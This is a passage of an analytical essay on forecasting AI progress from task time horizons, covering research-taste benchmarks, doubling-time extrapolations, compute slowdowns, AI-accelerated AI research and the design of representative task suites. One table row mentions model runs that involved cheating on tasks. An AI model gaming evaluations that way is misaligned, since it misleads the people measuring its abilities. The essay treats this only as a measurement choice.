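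In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have passed the experts about three and a half months before reaching Opus 5.5's level.

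*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' judgements of which of two AI safety research proposals is better with the preferences of experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test includes only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Even so, estimated agreement between people was 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%.

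With 92 pairs of proposals, a model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. The small test also makes progress hard to detect. If two models' errors were unrelated, their scores would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically clear, which is about half of the 27-point gap between guessing and human level.

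The most likely reason for the contrast is feedback. In *TasteVal*, a model sees the results of its experiments and can change its plan, and the researchers can measure how much computing power it needed. In *TASTE*, the model has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it and is scored only against other researchers' opinions, so a model with unusual but sound preferences would lose points. The tests also cover different research and report different models, which may explain part of the difference.

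*TasteVal*'s doubling time can't be compared directly with a time horizon's, because it describes how much computing power a model needs to make a given amount of progress, and the benefit of needing less depends on the task. If ten times as much experimentation improves a result by 10 points, doubling efficiency adds about three points. Still, the rate shows that at least one kind of research judgement has improved quickly. This suggests that the speed of improvement depends on whether the work produces a measurable result, and it counts against the idea that judgement as such is out of reach.

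### A fixed lag or a growing gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they object that most tests of that possibility use tasks where success is easy to verify. Their own project, CRUX, gives AI agents long, messy tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers the agents produced.

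*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also finds early evidence that it cannot. Both results are evidence of a gap, but neither shows that it is growing. Reviewers would reject the papers whether AI was two years behind on this work and improving at the usual rate, or hardly improving at all. Acceptance is also a high bar, so the papers could get much better before one was accepted.

The opposing view is that weaker domains follow the same path as software after a fixed delay. METR's comparison is the main evidence for it. METR suggested in 2025 that even domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week in that time takes about ten doublings, or one every six months. The improvement in designing evaluations also fits this view. But METR's evidence comes almost entirely from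 benchmarks, and METR says it doesn't know whether horizons on real tasks differ from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or grow at a different rate.

The main evidence for a growing gap is Naam's report that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown slowly. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's weaker results on real work.

A few months are too short to settle it. Suppose the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months, and the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison for OpenAI. If real work improves at the same rate, it is about 18 months behind and will stay 18 months behind. If its horizon takes twice as long to double, the gap widens:

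| Time from now | Gap with a fixed lag | Gap if real work improves half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 33-fold | 33-fold |
| 6 months | 33-fold | 59-fold |
| 1 year | 33-fold | 105-fold |
| 2 years | 33-fold | 333-fold |

If each measurement of the gap could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the change between two measurements would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. The gap would have grown 1.8-fold after six months, which is too little to tell the cases apart, and 3.2-fold after a year, which is just enough.

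Evaluators could avoid the wait by retesting models from the past two years on the same checkable and open-ended tasks, with equally generous budgets. For the open-ended tasks, the same experts would need to judge all the work together without knowing which model produced it, because their standards may rise as AI improves. They should also judge work by people who had an hour, a day or a week. A model's horizon on open-ended work would then be the time people need to produce something equally good. If open-ended work trails checkable work by a fixed lag, the two horizons will pass one hour, one day and one week the same number of months apart. If open-ended work is improving more slowly, that gap will grow each time.

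This comparison would still not identify the cause. To find it, a company could train one copy of a model further on checkable tasks only and compare it with the original on open-ended work. A large gain would mean that the skills carry over, as the fixed-lag view requires. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with better models and scaffolds. If they also ran the older models in the new scaffolds, they could tell how much of any improvement comes from the models.

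## Turning a growth rate into a forecast date

One formula converts a doubling time into a date:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present one. Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. METR's November 2026 update is the best source for the present horizon, because TH1.1 could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Faisal reports that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a 50-fold increase, which takes about 5.6 doublings.

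| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Months to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 20 | July 2028 |
| 4.3 months | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 24 | Late 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original long-run trend | 40 | Early 2030 |
| 12 months | Illustration of a slower domain | 68 | Mid-2032 |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving data | 113 | Spring 2036 |

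Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the present horizon could plausibly be 20 or 80 hours. An error of that size moves the forecast date by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months in the top row and 20 months in the bottom row.

The forecast date also depends on the starting date. METR says a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it, so a forecast should start from the model's release date. ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra by September, so starting from then would make every date in the table about two months earlier.

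A domain with a horizon one tenth as long needs another 3.3 doublings. That adds 12 months at the fastest rate in the table and 23 months at a doubling time of seven months.

### Which measurement choices move the date most

The table below starts from the 24-month forecast, with a present horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 4.3 months. Each row changes one choice, using the effect size found in research on that choice. Some of those effects come from a single model or from cybersecurity, so the figures are only a guide to which choices matter most.

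| Choice | Alternatives | Months between the two dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Checkable tasks, or real research work with a horizon 33 times shorter | 22 |
| Period fitted | Since 2019, or since 2024 | 20 |
| Runs with cheating | Count as failures, or as successes | 20 or more for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Whose times | Newcomers, or people who know the project | 10–18 |
| Success threshold | 50%, or 80% | 10–14 |
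| Token budget | 2.5 million, or 50 million | 9, from the growth rate alone |
| Task suite | TH1, or TH1.1 | 6 |
| Errors in human times | Uncorrected, or corrected | 2–5 |
| Success curve | A separate slope for each model, or a shared one | About 2 |
| Evaluation software | Vivaria, or Inspect | About 2 |

Most of the large differences between forecast dates come from the choice of what to forecast. The date when AI will reliably do real research work and the date when it will pass half of a set of software tests can be years apart. Timing and curve fitting, which take up much of the technical debate, move the date by a few months.

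The ranking depends on how far away the target is. An error in the level shifts every date by the same number of months, while an error in the growth rate shifts the date further with each doubling. For a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, only two doublings remain, and the choice of period moves the date by seven months instead of 20. For 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, it moves the date by 32 months.

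### Which period to fit

METR's doubling time for AI task horizons is 196 days measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, AI would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in 36, 24 and 16 months, respectively.

The long trend is based on more models and averages over several changes in how companies build AI. Rates for a single year are unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. Five months later, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was far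 shorter than either of his single-year figures, partly because it included models from late 2025.

The argument for extrapolating from the recent trend is that the causes of growth have changed, so the next two years are likely to resemble the last two more than they resemble 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) note in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

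The three rates can be tested against a later model. When METR published them in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, had the longest horizon on TH1.1, at 5.3 hours. Ten months after that release, the horizon would be 16 hours at the 196-day rate, 27 hours at the 131-day rate and 57 hours at the 89-day rate. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. That figure could be off by a factor of two and comes from a different suite, so it doesn't show which of the two recent trends is more accurate. It is evidence against the long-run 196-day trend, which would have been too slow even if Astra's true horizon were only 20 hours.

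The recent growth rates are therefore the better starting point for a target one or two years away, with the long-term trend as the slow case. This argument gets weaker as the target gets further away, because the recent fast growth has more time to end.

### Whether the doubling time will stay constant

METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fit the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR also considers an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But it points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data from that part could imply very different ceilings. Past horizons are therefore of little use for predicting when a slowdown might come.

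Small changes in the doubling time add up. In the next table, the horizon starts at 40 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months, and each doubling takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 10% less time | 16 | 22 | 36 |
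| The same time | 20 | 32 | Never |
| 10% more time | 26 | 49 | Never |

For the 2,000-hour target, a 10% change in the doubling time with each doubling shifts the forecast date about as much as choosing a doubling time of 3.6 months rather than 4.3. For an extremely long horizon, the same change determines whether the forecast is three years or never.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth builds on Cotra's point that long projects are easier to divide up than short tasks, and that very few tasks seem intrinsically a year long. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could divide up the work and keep good records, together they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Growing from a 40-hour horizon to an 80-hour one takes one doubling, or 3.6 months, compared with 20 months to reach a full work-year.

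Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Reaching a two-month horizon would take about three doublings, or 11 months. That is still a little over half the time forecast for reaching a horizon of a full work-year.

The doubling time could also change on longer tasks even if the models improve steadily, because Fithian showed that difficulty does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people.

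### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

The strongest argument for a slowdown is that horizons have grown together with the computing power companies use. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this relationship. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. Combined with the steady growth of both horizons and compute since 2019, this gives:

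future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time becomes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Language models within a family use the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. A single slope relating the logarithms of compute and horizon accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. The largest language models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

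They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delays the one at 80% success by seven years. Harder targets slip further because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for a year and every 7.2 months after that, the 2,000-hour target would slip by eight months and the 20,000-hour target by 20 months.

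The 2029 and 2033 dates are probably too late, because they start from the seven-month doubling trend of 2025 and the horizon has grown faster since. A horizon of 40 hours is two doublings short of a working month. If compute growth halves immediately from the old trend, the model gives a doubling time of 14 months, and even then the horizon would reach a working month in 28 months, in early 2029.

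The proportional relationship is more useful than the dates, but it depends on the strong assumption that compute is the only limit on research into algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version of the model in which researchers' labour contributes, so the horizon can keep growing quickly while growth in compute slows if labour grows fast enough. Hiring more people is unlikely to make labour grow that fast, but AI systems that do research might.

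### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is already happening. METR spent 11 weeks at the company studying internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

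According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

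Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The acceleration is also hard to see in published horizons. A 1.9-fold speedup would have cut the horizon's doubling time from 4.3 months to 2.3. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the horizon would then have passed 100 hours within ten months, but the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is 40 hours. The most likely explanation is that the two measures cover different models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear when Anthropic's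 internal models are included.

A forecaster who believes METR's estimate should expect public horizons to grow faster once companies release models that benefited from the speed-up. If horizons grew twice as fast as they do now, they would reach 2,000 hours in ten months instead of 20. But applying the whole speed-up to the 3.6-month doubling time would probably exaggerate its effect, because AI had already contributed to some of the progress reflected in that doubling time.

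Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must speed up research labour to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research on algorithms in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Because easy improvements run out sooner at a faster pace, Cotra puts the labour speed-up now needed at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

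The acceleration could also end as improvements get harder to find. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at its new speed. Progress slows again if AI's contribution stops growing, but the doubling time keeps shrinking if that contribution grows faster than improvements get harder to find, as in the upper rows of the table of changing doubling times.

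### How forecasters use the horizon

Cotra's own predictions show how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. In January 2026 she expected the horizon on METR's software tasks to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but she guessed higher because growth might have sped up. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. The November figure of about 40 hours is close to her original 80th percentile and less than half of her revised guess. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, so at the reported growth rate her second forecast was probably too high by about as much as her first was too low.

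The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, uses horizons to forecast when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's original model chose a horizon that AI would need to reach this milestone, then estimated how much more compute and algorithmic progress it would take to achieve that horizon.

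In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so by the simple formula, three years of work was 12.3 doublings away, or 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Lowering the requirement to one year removes nine months, and shortening the doubling time to four months removes another 16.

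That still leaves 43 months from February 2026, which puts the date in September 2029, later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028. To meet his date, the horizon would have to double every 2.6 months on average. His forecast therefore relies on growth getting faster, and anyone who expects a constant doubling time should get a later date from the same data.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should speed up. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder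 required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

Uplift provides a clearer target, but its present value is harder to measure. One METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters' overall medians were further apart, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Brendan Halstead's at January 2029 and Eli Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070.

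In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this figure to 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, something expected to take 12 months would take 16.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more than any measured horizon had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI and estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

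None of the simple extrapolations in that update uses a time horizon. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives a date between July and the end of 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data from one company and on one estimate whose interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

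### When the slowest kind of work sets the date

Most large goals need more than one kind of work. If AI must do all of it without help, it can reach the goal only once it can do every kind, so a forecast based on its fastest-growing skill will be too early.

Suppose that automating a research project requires a 2,000-hour horizon in software and a 40-hour horizon in open-ended judgement, such as deciding what to investigate. The software horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. The judgement horizon starts at about 73 minutes, 33 times lower, and may not grow as fast.

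| | Software ready | Judgement ready | Project automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 3.6 months | 20 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| Judgement doubles every 7.2 months | 20 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Same, with software twice as fast | 10 months | 36 months | 36 months |

In the first row, judgement is far behind today but doesn't delay the project, because the project needs a shorter horizon for judgement and that horizon grows at the same rate. In the other two rows, better software skills don't change the date. Averaging the two doubling times would give 5.4 months and a software date of 30 months, which is wrong in every case.

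Uncertainty makes the combined date later still. If two skills each have an independent 1 in 2 chance of being ready by a certain month, the chance that both are ready by then is 1 in 4. For four skills, it is 1 in 16. The true effect is smaller because the skills all belong to the same models, so their chances are not independent.

People can do the parts that AI can't, though, so progress may speed up long before automation is complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes this with a model in which AI research consists of many tasks, each of which limits the usefulness of the others. When AI can do a share *s* of the tasks, and running it costs nothing, research output can rise at most by a factor of:

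(1 / (1 − *s*))^2.56

If AI does 20% of the tasks, labour can speed up at most 1.8-fold, and at 50% the limit is about sixfold. Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up, which would require AI to do at least 59% of the tasks. The exponent used to calculate these limits comes from an estimate of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and a lower estimate would give tighter limits.

Running AI takes computing power, so the model includes efficiency as a second possible bottleneck, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Skills and efficiency can't substitute for each other, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The paper uses METR's horizon trend to estimate how fast AI takes over new tasks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if doubling the total research effort more than doubles both quantities. The central estimates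 were 3.45 for skills and 1.07 for efficiency, each with an interval that extends well below the threshold of one. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the bottleneck in 80%.

On these estimates, a shorter doubling time for the horizon would usually change the forecast little, because the horizon measures the part of the process that is already fast enough. The paper omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could be another bottleneck.

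The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI research may depend mostly on skills that are improving quickly. Much of the research consists of writing code, running experiments and optimising a number, all of which a program can check. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 also used experiments more efficiently than human experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. If the reply is right, AI could automate AI research while still doing badly at many other jobs, and then help improve its weaker skills. The models' weak results on judgement tasks are evidence against the reply, unless a company can make up for poor judgement by trying many more ideas.

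Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change, rather than AI capability, to determine when AI changes the economy. The differences between METR's self-contained tasks and ordinary jobs partly support this view. If a company needs three years to reorganise its work once AI is capable enough, the fastest and slowest software rates in the first table give 56 and 76 months until the change is complete. The later date is only 1.4 times as far away, although the doubling times differ almost twofold.

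Adoption can be fast in some fields. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" within a few months. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research before they release it, so adoption will probably delay AI's effects on AI research much less than its effects on hospitals or law firms.

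## What a representative set of tasks would require

A time horizon depends on the population of tasks it is measured over. Fithian and Nguyen define a model's success curve as its average success on tasks of each length in that population, so a different population can give a different horizon. A suite can therefore be representative only of a specific population, such as all paid work, remote work, software work or AI research.

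The choice of tasks changes the measured growth rate whenever AI improves at different speeds on different kinds of work. Suppose the best model's horizon is 16 hours on checkable tasks, doubling every four months, and one hour on open-ended tasks, doubling every eight months. Suppose also that both success curves have a slope of 0.6. The table gives the horizon for different mixes of the two kinds of task. Each mix has the same proportions at every task length.

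| Share of checkable tasks | Horizon now | Horizon after two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 hours | 1,024 hours | 4.0 months |
| 80% | 10 hours | 580 hours | 4.1 months |
| 50% | 4 hours | 91 hours | 5.3 months |
| 20% | 1.6 hours | 14 hours | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8.0 months |

All five rows describe the same AI progress. If horizons doubled every four months on both kinds of task, they would do so on every mixture too, and the weights would affect only the level. Since nobody knows whether horizons are growing more slowly on open-ended work, nobody can yet say how much the choice of task population affects the growth rate.

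### Finding a list to sample from

The research question should determine the population of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues chose their November 2026 evaluations for their relevance to speeding up AI research, so a horizon measured on those tasks provides little evidence about employment in general. The designer then needs a list of the work in the chosen population.

| Population | Possible list | What the list leaves out |
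|---|---|---|
| All paid work | O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations and their tasks | Actual examples, with files and times |
| Remote work | Contracts on freelance platforms | Long-term jobs and most teamwork |
| Software work | Companies' records of code changes and bug reports | Planning, discussion and anything nobody recorded |
| AI research | Work logs inside AI companies | Ideas nobody tried, and most outsiders have no access |

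O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, but an entry such as writing fiction or nonfiction prose could mean an afternoon's work or several years', so someone still has to produce a specific example. For *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build tasks from their own work and match them to O\*NET entries. These tasks are realistic, but the professionals chose which to submit and may have preferred ones that were easy to package.

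Freelance contracts already define separate tasks, since each comes with a brief, a price and a finished product. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork. They used Upwork's categories because O\*NET describes the continuing responsibilities of a job rather than a single project. But clients outsource only work that is easy to hand over, so contracts are a poor guide to what employees do.

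### Dividing the sample and choosing weights

A simple random sample could contain very few long or hard-to-check tasks. The designer can prevent this by dividing the list into cells by domain, length and ease of checking, sampling from every cell, and weighting each cell by its real share of the work. Five domains, four ranges of length and two levels of ease of checking would make 40 cells.

Researchers need to fix the rules for including tasks before anyone sees how models perform. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and they would have learned little from including them. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to stay difficult, but the remaining sample understates how well AI does on freelance work as a whole.

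Task weights are often arbitrary. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how workers in 876 occupations divide their time. They took the frequency of each task from O\*NET's surveys, asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer, and solved for task lengths that fit its answers and add up to a normal working day. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks were exposed to AI under an earlier weighting, but those tasks took only 16% of working time. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed to AI, moving the top of the list from clerical towards analytical work.

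Weighting tasks by hours gives long tasks a large influence on the average score. GDPval's 1,320 tasks have a median length of 4 hours and a mean of 8.6 hours, and the longest takes 605 hours. That one task would carry 5% of the total weight. The weighted average of all 1,320 tasks would be only about as precise as an average of 144 equally weighted tasks.

A horizon is less sensitive to the choice between weighting tasks by hours and by frequency, because it compares tasks of the same length. Among four-hour tasks, both methods give the same proportions. The weights should still reflect how often people do each task, so that a daily task counts for more than a yearly one. Weighting by wages changes the mix at each length, because an hour of a manager's work then counts for more than an hour of a clerk's.

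### Timing people and scoring open-ended work

Patwardhan and colleagues used the professionals' own reports of how long each task took, which other experts reviewed. The median for the 220 public tasks was five hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, gives a median of 2.3 hours for GDPval, using new annotations for the public tasks. If the ratio between the two estimates is similar for short and long tasks, this twofold disagreement changes the estimated horizon but not its doubling time, like the constant timing errors in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Timing attempts at a sample of tasks of several lengths would show whether the ratio is similar.

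Open-ended work also needs people to score it. For GDPval, experts compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. A first comparison took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so scoring one model on 220 tasks would take up to 3,600 hours and cost up to $170,000. Scoring ten models to measure a trend would cost up to $1.7 million, excluding the cost of human baselines.

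Mazeika and colleagues' reviewers needed only 11 minutes on average to decide whether a reasonable client would accept a project, and they agreed 94% of the time. Agreement that high could arise by chance, because the best AI agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

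The two scoring questions also set different standards. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against GDPval's professionals, but other experts rated only about 29% of a sample of its losses bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's work. If that sample is typical, at least 80% of GPT-5's work was usable. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a rise from 39% to 80% corresponds to a horizon more than eight times as long. A suite therefore has to keep one standard from year to year, and its graders should rescore some old work each time to check that their expectations have not risen.

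### Linking versions and keeping tasks private

As horizons grow, any set of tasks soon becomes too easy, so a suite needs to be replaced regularly. Each version should share a core of unchanged tasks with the previous one so that the trend stays comparable. If a model does no better on the core tasks but its horizon is twice as long on the new version, the new tasks account for the difference.

No core set of tasks can stay useful for very long. If the best horizon doubles every four months, a task four times as long as today's best horizon will equal the best horizon in eight months and be only a quarter as long in 16. After that, the best models will usually solve the task, so it will give little information about them. A yearly revision therefore has to carry over mostly the longest tasks and link each version to the next, and every link adds some error.

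Linking task suites also requires access to old models. METR could not retest some of its earlier models on TH1.1 because companies had withdrawn them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing next year's tasks early and running current models on them before those models are withdrawn.

Most tasks should also stay unpublished, so that developers can't train on them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and OpenAI has published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. If the public tasks were chosen at random, a higher score on them than on the private tasks would suggest that a model had seen the answers. On TH1.1 that comparison is unclear because all five of its RE-Bench tasks are public, so the public and private sets contain different kinds of work.

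### What existing samples cover

No current sample meets all these requirements, though several come closer to ordinary work than METR's suite does.

| Sample | Population | Size | Human times | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.1 | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 228 tasks | 71% timed | Almost all other work |
| Survey by Mertens and colleagues | Text-based O\*NET tasks that AI could speed up | 6,648 tasks | Workers' estimates | Tools, files and work in several stages |
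| GDPval | Mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors | 1,320 tasks | Professionals' reports | Physical work, communication, unwritten knowledge |
| GDPWorks | Adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44 | 83 tasks | Experts' estimates | Weights for the size of each occupation |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories | 240 projects | Freelancers' reports | Teamwork, contact with clients, delayed results |

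GDPval draws its tasks from sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Each occupation received about 30 tasks regardless of its size, so the overall score does not weight occupations by their share of the economy. The task instructions also give the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what the task required.

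*Joules-to-GDP* introduces GDPWorks, which has longer tasks than GDPval. The median task takes four hours, compared with 2.3 in GDPval on the same kind of estimate, and a typical task comes with six reference files instead of one. But GDPWorks averages only about two tasks for each new occupation.

The Remote Labor Index has the longest tasks of the broad samples, with a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The mean matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. In October 2025, every agent failed at least 97% of the projects, so the index was too hard to yield a 50% horizon. Mazeika and colleagues could still rank the agents by judging which of two failed attempts came closer to success, and newer models generally ranked higher. Such a ranking can reveal progress early, but it can't be converted into human time.

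*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from 2,131 O\*NET tasks in 287 occupations that use computers, groups them by skill, and builds a few tasks for each skill, such as data analysis or design. This covers many occupations with few tasks, but it assumes that an AI that can analyse one company's data can do the same for an insurer or a hospital. Researchers could not calculate a separate growth rate for each field from such a sample.

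Benchmarks as a whole are less representative of the labour market. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 AI agent benchmarks to O\*NET. Most of the examples involved computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers favour work that is easy to describe and check.

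Management and nursing are almost absent from horizon data. GDPval's format could include a nurse's written records or a manager's budget, but it excludes caring for a patient and settling a dispute between colleagues. A designer can still calculate how much such gaps could change the horizon. Suppose 30% of the work at every length is missing from the sample. To reach 50% overall, AI must succeed at 71% of the measured work if it always fails at the missing work, but only 29% if it always succeeds at it. With a slope of 0.6, the true horizon would be about a third as long as the measured one in the first case and nearly three times as long in the second. If more than half the work is missing and AI can do none of it, there is no 50% horizon.

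### How many tasks a horizon needs

With a slope of 0.6, one doubling of task length near the horizon changes the success rate by about 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for a success rate near 50% is 1.96 × 0.5 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of independent tasks. Dividing by 0.15 converts it into doublings:

margin of error in doublings = 6.5 / √*n*

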